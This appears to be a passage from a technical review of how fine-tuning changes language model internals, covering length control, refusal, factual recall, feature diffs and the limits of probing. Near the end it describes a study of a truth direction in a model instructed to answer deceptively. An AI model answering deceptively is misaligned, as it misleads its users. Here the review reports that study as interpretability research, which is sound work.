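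Steering can also shorten reasoning. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) learned a single vector from 100 pairs of verbose and concise solutions, while limiting how far it could shift the model's output probabilities. The vector reduced the number of tokens by up to 69.4% on five reasoning benchmarks without loss of accuracy, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This fits Wang and Reid's finding that much of the extra text in long solutions doesn't help. But steering is often unreliable, and even when it works, a vector that shortens answers may be unrelated to what made them long. To show a connection, researchers would have to find that SFT on long reasoning moves the model's states in the opposite direction.

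### Components that track length

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) looked for the components that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses to meet a stated length. They paired prompts of the form "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" with requests for a shorter sentence ending in the same word. They ran the model on the longer request and cut off its output just before the point where the shorter sentence would end. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the state at the token "-word" with the state from the shorter request and measured the logit of "telescope".

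From about layer 4 to layer 18, the copied state made the model much more likely to finish the sentence early. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, so later tokens must have picked up the length information by then. In layer 18, only three attention heads carried a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to later tokens, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached its target length. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. The patching is good evidence that the state at "-word" controls the length of the sentence. The evidence for the heads comes from the size of their outputs, which is weaker than showing that the countdown fails without them.

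The model can also infer a target length from its prompt. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, replacing the model's internal states at their closing marks with those from a prompt with shorter strings made it predict an earlier end to the next string. Training on short answers might set a similar implicit target, but these experiments did not involve fine-tuning. They also tested where sentences and strings end, which does not settle how long an answer is, because a model can finish a ten-word sentence and then write another.

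### Length before and after fine-tuning

Few studies compare how a model represents length before and after SFT, so there is less evidence on causes here than for refusal or factual recall. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*. They had models shorten news sentences and trained a small neural network to predict, from one component's output, how many tokens the model had written so far. Attention outputs in the second layer were among the best predictors, explaining up to 99% of the variance.

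They then tested each of that output's 5,120 coordinates, or units, separately in Llama-2-13B-Chat, before and after fine-tuning the model with LoRA on the same task. The table lists the three units that explained the most variance for each kind of prompt, with the share each explained.

| Length information in the prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 (11%), 110 (10%), 435 (9%) | 2741 (42%), 1380 (35%), 371 (34%) |
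| Number of tokens to delete | 2100 (14%), 110 (10%), 435 (6%) | 1380 (39%), 371 (38%), 2741 (37%) |
| Original length, tokens to delete and tokens to keep | 371 (38%), 2741 (32%), 1380 (23%) | 371 (40%), 2741 (39%), 1380 (34%) |

Before fine-tuning, units 371, 2741 and 1380 were the best predictors of length only when the prompt gave detailed length information. Afterwards, they were the best predictors for every prompt. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model use existing units more widely rather than create new ones, much as Prakash and colleagues found for the circuit that tracks objects in boxes.

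However, the network predicted the number of tokens written so far, not the final length. A model needs that running count for many purposes besides stopping. The fine-tuned model also wrote different summaries, so the two sets of figures come from different texts and may cover different ranges of positions.

Moon and colleagues tested whether the units affect length by multiplying their values by a constant. In one example, the original model wrote a seven-word summary. Multiplying the ten units that best predicted position by −10 lengthened it to 19 words, and multiplying them by 10 shortened it to six. Doing the same to the ten worst predictors changed nothing. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share key and value matrices, scaling the best units controlled length effectively only after fine-tuning.

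This last result suggests that fine-tuning made length depend more on these units, which the probes couldn't show. It doesn't establish that this dependence caused the change in summary length. Researchers could test that by copying the units' values from the fine-tuned model into the original and checking whether its summaries change in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also compared length probes before and after training, but they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, instead of SFT. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for matching a requested length and also trained it to count the words in its own answers. After this training, a linear probe at the first token of the answer predicted the final length better than it did in the original model. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as improved planning.

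A simpler explanation is possible because the prompts all stated a length. Both versions may represent the requested length equally well, but the trained version follows it more closely, so a probe that reads only the requested length would predict that version's answer lengths better. Training the probe to predict the requested length instead of the actual one would help separate these explanations. The probes also used only 100 prompts, and each state contains thousands of values.

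Another of their experiments suggests that a model's ability to represent length is partly separate from its ability to control it. Training models only to count words in finished text barely changed how well they followed length instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 out of 100, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's from 46.0 to 46.8. Reinforcement learning after the counting practice improved control by an average of 3.9 points more than reinforcement learning alone. Better information about length thus seems to help only once training also rewards the model for using it.

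The terse biomedical models of Shi and colleagues would be a good place to look for a cause. If the fine-tuned version gives the end token higher log-odds than the original at the same points in a letter, researchers could patch between the two to find the components responsible. If the log-odds are similar, they should look at what determines the content of the fine-tuned version's letters, starting with the first sentence.

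## Do the trade-offs share a mechanism?

After fine-tuning, a model may answer harmful requests that it can still recognise as harmful. It may also get facts wrong that it can still state correctly when prompted differently. In both cases, the model retains more than its answers suggest, so the trade-offs may share a mechanism. Researchers have proposed three accounts. One is that fine-tuning leaves the model's abilities intact and makes small changes that control when it uses them. Another is that tasks interfere because they use the same components. The third is that training repurposes some of the model's features and suppresses others. These accounts are compatible, but none is well supported across refusal, facts and length.

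### A thin layer of control

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with artificial tasks so that they could know which abilities a model had. In the main experiment, they pretrained a small transformer to count how often a, b or c occurs in a string of letters, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly every time by counting the a's and adding one.

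When b had been very rare in the pretraining questions, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where this pattern held. It had apparently kept its old ability and added a small correction, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. They looked for the wrapper in three ways:

- They deleted the neurons that most impaired counting a. After 5 to 15 deletions the model could count a again, and it got worse at the new task.
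- They fitted linear probes to the output of each layer. The probes could usually still recover the number of a's.
- They trained the model on the old task again. It reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had been pretrained to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

They also trained small language models to write children's stories with particular features, such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of the stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of training on twists raised that to 56%. A control model whose pretraining data contained no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same 30 steps.

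This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. But the counting data made a wrapper the easy solution, so we can't tell from this experiment how often ordinary fine-tuning produces one. The result also depended on the learning rate. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth, the probes recovered the old count less accurately in the models that had rarely seen b.

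In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the outcome might vary. They pretrained transformers on an artificial language with four levels, in which each symbol expands into a pair of symbols at the level below. In one version, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only three of them.

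The model soon stopped writing the other three expansions but could still interpret them. When the researchers replaced an expansion in the context with one that the model no longer wrote, the model's internal state before the next token hardly changed, and it still predicted that token well. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the early change to a consistent training signal and the late one to accumulated noise in the weight updates. A simple calculation shows why noise takes longer. Suppose each update moves the weights by a distance $\eta$, the learning rate. If all updates point the same way, the weights travel a distance $d$ in $d/\eta$ steps. If the updates point in random directions, the weights are only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ from their starting point after $t$ steps, so covering the same distance takes

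$$t \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

With $d = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, the consistent updates need 100 steps and the random ones need 10,000. Halving the learning rate raises these to 200 and 40,000. In the experiments, the time until the model stopped writing the dropped expansions scaled with $1/\eta$, and the time until it stopped understanding them scaled with $1/\eta^2$. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the later loss of understanding, which is further evidence that drift in the weights causes it.

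An ability can therefore be intact early in fine-tuning and gone later. The researchers saw the same order of events in a transformer they pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one, but they have not shown how many steps a large chat model would take to lose an ability this way.

Evidence from larger models mostly supports the idea that fine-tuning makes shallow changes. A review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), concludes that current methods mainly make shallow edits to existing representations and circuits. *HyperRepair* (2026) adds a small side network to a fine-tuned model without changing the model's own weights. Across two models and 15 general benchmarks, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in their new domains. A small network is unlikely to contain all those general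 abilities itself, so much of what they require probably survived fine-tuning.

Weakened refusal fits this account best of the three trade-offs. Harm recognition survives fine-tuning, and as few as ten safety examples can restore refusals. But most of the models that Cao and colleagues probed had only 200 steps of LoRA training, so their results don't rule out a gradual loss of harm recognition over longer training.

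The account explains only some factual errors. It fits the trivia answers that Chen and colleagues recovered by putting four worked examples in the prompt. It does not explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts about places with realistic names did much more damage than facts about random identifiers, since a general tendency to answer badly should do similar damage whichever new facts the model learned. For length, the biomedical models that wrote one-line letters but kept their exam scores seem to have a thin layer of control, though that evidence comes only from their outputs.

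### Tasks that share components

Li and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning does more damage to tasks that depend on the same connections as the task being trained. They fully fine-tuned four models on six datasets, two each for judging whether a review is positive (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA) and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba). The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, which have between 124 million and 7 billion parameters.

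For each task, the researchers used edge attribution patching to find the 400 most important connections. When they switched off all the others, the models kept at least 90% of their performance. They then measured what share of the 400 connections any two tasks had in common, and how much training on one task reduced performance on the other. There were 24 ordered pairs of datasets from different kinds of task, such as reviews for training and translation for testing.

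Li and colleagues report that greater overlap went with greater loss in all four models, but the results they list for individual pairs support this in only two. The last column below gives the rank correlation for those results.

| Model | Connections in common | Loss on the other task | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 31–43% | 0–84% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 28–42% | 4–99% | 0.6 |
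| Llama-3.2-1B | 20–35% | 2–99% | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4–47% | 0–88% | −0.2 |

For GPT-2 Small, the graph shows a correlation of 0.5, which doesn't match the listed results. In Llama-2-7B, the pair with the smallest overlap had the largest loss.

Even where the correlation was positive, the choice of training task mattered more than the overlap. Llama-3.2-1B lost 53–99% of its performance on other tasks after training on reviews, but only 2–29% after training on questions or translation, although the overlaps were similar. A model that has learned to answer every prompt with "positive" or "negative" will fail at translation regardless of which connections the two tasks share, so many of these losses may occur because the model gives answers it learned for the training task.

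Sharing connections isn't harmful in itself either. When the two datasets were of the same kind, they had 8–51% of their connections in common, and training on one improved performance on the other in 23 of 24 cases. What matters is whether the new task needs the shared weights to change in a way that hurts the old one. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) measures this separately for each weight $\theta_j$ with the product

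$$s_j = \frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

If $s_j$ is negative, a training step that adjusts weight $j$ to fit the new data raises the loss on the old data. $s_j$ was negative for 50–75% of weights. The lower end is little evidence of conflict, because unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs about half the time. But the sum of $s_j$ over all weights was also negative, so the conflict outweighed the agreement.

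### Freezing the shared components

Li and colleagues also tested whether the shared components cause the loss, since a correlation between overlap and loss would not show this. They identified the components that two tasks shared, froze them, and fine-tuned the remaining weights on the first task. In all nine combinations they list, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B.

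The percentages are relative to the score after ordinary fine-tuning. If that training cuts a score from 80 to 20, a gain of 50% raises it to 30, which recovers a sixth of the loss. In one case, the gain is too large to be recovery alone. Training Llama-3.2-1B on questions reduced its translation scores by at most 13%, yet freezing the shared components raised the translation score by 46%. Either freezing did something besides preventing damage, or the two experiments differed in some other way.

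Freezing any large group of components limits how much a model can change, so the frozen models may have forgotten less partly because they learned less. Li and colleagues did not freeze an equal number of randomly chosen components for comparison, and they give scores only for the second task. The experiment therefore shows that protecting these components can reduce forgetting, but not that it works better than protecting others.

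### The layers that change most

In Li and colleagues' models, the layers that changed most were often not the most important ones, so they may not be the cause of a trade-off. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention patterns were spread more evenly. In a separate comparison of hidden states, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

A component's contribution to a change in behaviour is roughly the change in its output times the slope of the score with respect to that output, as in edge attribution patching. If one component's output changes by 10 and the slope is 0.1, the score changes by 1. If another component's output changes by only 2 but the slope is 3, the score changes by 6. Ranking the components by change alone would put them in the wrong order. Ranking them by importance alone can also give the wrong order, because an important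 component may not have changed at all.

The amount of change also varied greatly between models. The average divergence between attention patterns before and after fine-tuning was about 7–10 in Llama-3.2-1B and below 1 in Llama-2-7B. Measurements in very small models may therefore overestimate how much fine-tuning changes larger ones.

### Circuit damage under two kinds of training

Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than SFT. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether it also damages circuits less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning. In each version, they searched for the attention heads that control answers to chemistry questions. To do this, they trained a mask that replaces some heads' outputs with those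 from a different question, with the goal of changing the answer by replacing as few heads as possible.

The original model's circuit contained 297 heads, or 52% of the total. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original 297. After reinforcement learning, the circuit had about 296 heads and included 68% of the original 297.

With circuits this large, much of the overlap would occur by chance. The model has 576 heads, so a random set of 265 would include on average

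$$\frac{265}{576} \approx 46\%$$

of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The SFT model's overlap was thus only 6 points above chance, compared with 17 points after reinforcement learning. The difference is still there, but it could mean either that SFT reorganised most of the circuit or that the search finds different heads each time. Repeating the search on the original model would help to distinguish these explanations.

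The training order also complicates the claim that reinforcement learning preserves circuits. Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so if the figures are right, it must have restored heads that had dropped out of the circuit. The circuits are also for chemistry questions, which resemble the training task, so changes in them don't show what happened to the heads that supported the abilities the model lost. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found no sign that either kind of training altered the original model's most necessary heads more than its other heads.

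### Separate circuits and selective refusal

A synthetic experiment gives much better evidence that sharing components can cause over-refusal. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. The model had to infer which one to copy from four solved examples in the prompt. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining. For others, 90% of the early pretraining examples were of one task, and the mix gradually became equal.

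All 100 models pretrained on the uneven mix learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 pretrained on the even mix did. The researchers then fine-tuned these successful models to refuse one task, while using 10% of the training examples to train them to keep performing the other. The models with uneven pretraining learned to refuse almost only the intended task. Those with even pretraining also refused many examples of the other task, particularly early in fine-tuning.

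To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average in the pretrained models, before any refusal training.

| Pretraining | Copying the first symbol, after ablation | Copying the last symbol, after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 52% | 43% |
| Uneven mix, last-symbol task first | 2% | 99% |

After even pretraining, both tasks depended on the second attention layer. After uneven pretraining, only one did, and the other relied mainly on the second MLP. Patching showed that refusal training had built on whichever components already did the task. In the evenly pretrained models, taking one of the second attention layer's inputs from a prompt the model refused and copying it into a prompt the model would normally answer could make the model refuse.

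Because the researchers controlled the order of pretraining, the experiment shows that pretraining can affect how selective later refusals are. Based on the ablations, separate circuits are a likely reason. Models with more specialised circuits also over-refused less across a range of training settings, including a few cases where even pretraining had produced specialised circuits.

The result may carry over to real refusals, but the setting is different. Unlike the toy model, a chat model doesn't have one task to refuse and another to perform, and the same sensitive words occur in harmful and harmless requests. In Llama, the directions for over-refusal and for refusing harmful requests overlap only partly. The model may therefore use some of the same components for both, but we can't tell which from the toy experiment.

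Shared components explain less about factual recall. The new facts with realistic names and those with random identifiers presumably passed through many of the same MLPs, but only the facts with realistic names did much damage. The two sets differ in the similarity of their internal representations, which a list of shared components doesn't capture. The question-answering datasets that Li and colleagues used also supply the answer in a passage, so they don't test closed-book recall. The models trained to classify reviews may offer a hint about answer length, because their training answers were very short, but the researchers measured task scores, not answer length.

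### Features that training repurposes or suppresses

Two tasks can also use the same component for different features, so some researchers compare the features themselves. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a direction in the Llama-3.1-8B base model that makes a reasoning model trained from it backtrack and reconsider. The same direction doesn't produce backtracking in the base model, so fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new effect.

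*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* tests reuse and suppression separately. SFT on worked reasoning improved the model's reasoning but severely reduced its general performance. A crosscoder showed that the training had repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppressed features that only the base model uses. Blocking the training gradients for the shared features eliminated the gain in reasoning, while blocking them for the base-only features left it intact.

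The loss of general ability may therefore be avoidable, but only if the suppression caused it. The direct test would be to protect the base-only features and check whether general performance returns.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning more fairly than Rojas Nunez and colleagues did, because both methods started from the same base model and used the same maths data. The table gives accuracy on maths problems (MATH500), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) and science questions (SciQ).

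| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26% | 20% | 79% |
| After SFT | 68% | 20% | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | 77% | 51% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40% | 78% | 87% |
| After SFT | 69% | 30% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 91% |

In crosscoder comparisons, most features were common to the base and fine-tuned models. SFT added many features that seemed specific to the fine-tuned model, and some of the base model's features seemed to disappear. With reinforcement learning, far fewer features seemed to appear or disappear. The SFT-specific features formed early, and mostly the same ones remained the most distinctive until the end of training.

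Shi, Han and colleagues also intervened, but on features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. They chose questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. Setting 50 features to zero in the 4-billion-parameter model, or 16 in the larger one, made 14–46% of the correct answers wrong. Amplifying the same features in the base models corrected 13–56% of their wrong answers.

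These effects are hard to interpret because the base model starts at 0% on the chosen questions and the other model at 100%, so any disturbance that changes some answers can only raise the first score and lower the second. Intervening on random features at the same strength would provide the missing comparison. The interventions also don't show whether the features that SFT suppressed caused its losses on CommonsenseQA and SciQ.

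### When is a feature really new?

A crosscoder can label a feature as new to the fine-tuned model even when the base model also has it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces this error to the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. The penalty can shrink the base model's vector for a feature to zero even though the feature helps describe that model. It can also make a concept appear new when the base model represents it with a combination of other features. The crosscoders of Shi, Han and colleagues used this kind of penalty, so their counts of new features may be too high. But this error doesn't easily explain why SFT produced more new features than reinforcement learning.

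Many of the spurious features disappear with BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active features. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the remaining chat-specific features included ones for false information and personal questions. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also lists features for refusal and for several of its triggers, such as stereotypes. This suggests that chat training adds some refusal features, but it doesn't show that harmless fine-tuning later suppresses them.

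A feature can be specific to the fine-tuned model and still have little to do with the behaviour. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on maths by reinforcement learning with LoRA. They found largely the same model-specific features across random seeds, but removing those features did not detectably harm maths performance more than removing random features of the same size. The test used 100 questions and could have missed a small effect, but reliably finding the same features is evidently not enough to identify the cause.

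The descriptions of features need testing too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were more active in reasoning than in other text. Depending on the model and dataset, 45–90% of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. A feature labelled "reasoning" may respond mostly to words such as "therefore".

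### Similar states with different features

Ordinary similarity measures can completely miss changes in features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small chat model, on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school maths, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The training set for tools had 50 examples, and the others had 2,000 each. Chopra then compared each copy's internal states with the original model's, both directly and through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original.

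The cosine similarity between the raw states stayed at 0.96 or higher in all three layers tested. The similarity between the active features fell to 0.56 in layer 22 of 26 for the sentence task, and to 0.71 for maths and refusal.

Both figures can be right, because a large part that all states have in common can hide a change in a smaller part. Take the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is

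$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99.$$

Without the constant first coordinate, the two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. If the second and third coordinates stand for two features, the vectors share no active feature apart from the constant one.

The autoencoder can also exaggerate a small change. It sets a feature to zero when the feature's activation is below a threshold, so if the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.01 to 0.99 switches the feature off. A drop in feature similarity therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model behaves differently. Chopra did not test whether restoring the old features would restore any lost ability.

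Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupted more features in an early layer (30) than in a late one (10). But the analysis collected ten features for every unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect only three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. That is too few to show that safety training works differently. The finding that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features is also based on few features. Features for computer code made up 40% of those the sentence task disrupted in the late layer, but that was four out of ten.

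### Features behind facts and length

For facts, the best evidence for this account comes from *MoRFI*, which recovered some correct answers by suppressing features that had grown with the share of unknown facts. This combines two of the accounts, since fine-tuning had strengthened certain features, which interfered with knowledge still in the weights.

Features can also affect when a model stops. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, found directions specific to reasoning models that could make them overthink or reason more briefly. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reports features that make a model give its final answer when steered one way and continue reasoning when steered the other. These experiments show that such features can control length in a reasoning model, but not that they lengthen its answers in normal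 use. The experiments also don't cover ordinary chat models that learned to write short answers.

A single feature may also affect several abilities at once. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the feature most active during reasoning made answers longer and more repetitive, with 63% less varied vocabulary, and made the model worse at giving its answer in the required format. If fine-tuning weakened such a feature, reasoning, format and length could all change together. But suppressing other features had different and sometimes opposite effects on the reasoning text. Repetition is also a common sign that an intervention has simply disrupted the model.

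## What can a probe not show about causes?

Much of the evidence on refusal and answer length comes from linear probes. A probe can show that a model's internal state contains some information, but the rest of the model may not use it. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this problem to how probes are trained. Researchers train the probe on states saved from an already trained model, and make no further use of the model's own output.

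In an invented example, a model's state at some layer has two coordinates. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the request contains alarming words and −1 if it doesn't. The second, $h_2$, is 1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The original model's later layers compute a refusal score, $h_1 + 3h_2$, and the model refuses when the score is positive and answers when it is negative. Fine-tuning changes only those later layers, which now compute the score as $3h_1$.

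| Request | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Label from a probe on $h_2$ | Lead before fine-tuning | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I rob a bank? | 1 | 1 | harmful | 4 | 3 |
| How can I read my neighbour's email? | −1 | 1 | harmful | 2 | −3 |
| How can I kill a Python process? | 1 | −1 | harmless | −2 | 3 |
| How can I open a bank account? | −1 | −1 | harmless | −4 | −3 |

The probe labels all four requests correctly in both models because the models have identical states, even though the fine-tuned model answers a harmful request and refuses a harmless one. The models differ when $h_2$ is set to zero. The original model's leads become 1, −1, 1 and −1, so two of its four responses change, while nothing changes in the fine-tuned model.

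### Information that the task did not need

Models often encode information that does not help with their training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small neural networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this version with 78% accuracy, compared with 80% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

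Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When they started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63–64% with either training set. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, the networks also encoded whether an irrelevant letter appeared later in the string, though smaller networks did so less.

A fine-tuned language model inherits far more from pretraining than these networks did. Base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, so finding the same separation in a fine-tuned model doesn't show that its refusals depend on that separation. The past-tense experiment suggests that researchers could check whether fine-tuning taught a model some property by fine-tuning a second copy on data in which the property never varies. If a probe works equally well on both copies, the model did not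 need to learn the property from the fine-tuning data.

### What the model encodes and what the probe learns

A probe has weights of its own, so it may learn a task even when the model's states contribute little. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

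| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe memorised random tags almost as well as it recognised parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right.

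Accuracy on the control task also depends on the states, because a probe can memorise random tags more easily if the states make each word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that this accuracy comes from the probe alone. In ELMo, the first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy and selectivity could also rank a model and its fine-tuned version differently, so researchers who compare probes fitted separately to the two should run the control task on both.

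Random tags suit single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. For language models, researchers often shuffle the labels instead. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe to predict how many tokens were left in Llama's answers to maths problems. Its average error was 34.5 tokens, compared with 66.5 for a probe trained on shuffled lengths and 70.2 for a constant guess. Memorisation therefore can't explain the probe's success. But shuffling also breaks the link between surface features of the text and length, so it doesn't test whether the probe relies on those features.

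A more targeted shuffle can test for one shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching in states from early in the chain succeeds more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves this shortcut. On average, the real probes had an AUROC 0.28 higher than the controls in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

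### Removing a property and watching the behaviour

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from a model's states and measuring how its behaviour changed. They fitted linear classifiers for the property, removed the directions those classifiers used, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. BERT, an early language model, then predicted words from the altered states. Before any removal, it got 94% of the words right.

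| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite accurately, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

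The last column controls for general damage. For syntactic roles, the procedure removed 738 directions, nearly all of those in BERT's states, and removing as many random ones was almost as harmful. In a second control, the researchers gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy returned to 97% for parts of speech but reached only 74% for syntactic roles, so the procedure must have removed other information along with the syntactic roles.

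*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of them. It also tested two newer methods that remove only about one direction per class, and both passed the random-direction control in all three tests. For the 12 parts of speech, the original method lowered word accuracy from 94% to 73%, and the newer ones only to 87% and 90%, although they removed the property at least as thoroughly. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but less than the original method suggested.

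A good removal method therefore needs to erase the whole property and change little else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures how fully a method erases the property as completeness, and how little else it changes as selectivity. This selectivity is a different quantity from the selectivity of a probe. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. A method that erases the whole property but has a selectivity of 0.5 scores 0.67. A method that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so it scores 0. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

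If removing a property from one layer has no effect, the model may still use that property elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers than the one they altered. Their method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers could still use information stored in a nonlinear form.

### Do the criticisms hold for large language models?

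Recent experiments on larger models find the same gap between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses, but they also show that probes can find directions that affect behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed the model's True or False answer for 18% of statements.

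They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features responsible. If the probe's direction is $w$ and feature $i$ has vector $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

One way to find the important features is to rank them by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how closely each aligns with the probe. The table compares this ranking with others, with 16 features removed each time.

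| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6% | 0.16 |
| Aligned with the probe, and the model's answer is sensitive to them | 12% | 0.05 |
| Contribute most to the probe's score, counting activation | 18% | 0.40 |
| Random | 1% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe had only a weak effect on the answers, even though removing them shifted the probe's score more than removing the features in the second row did. One reason is that a feature can be closely aligned with the probe but rarely active. Taking activation into account solved much of this problem, so the failure comes from interpreting the probe's weights alone rather than from probing itself. The experiment covers only one layer of one model.

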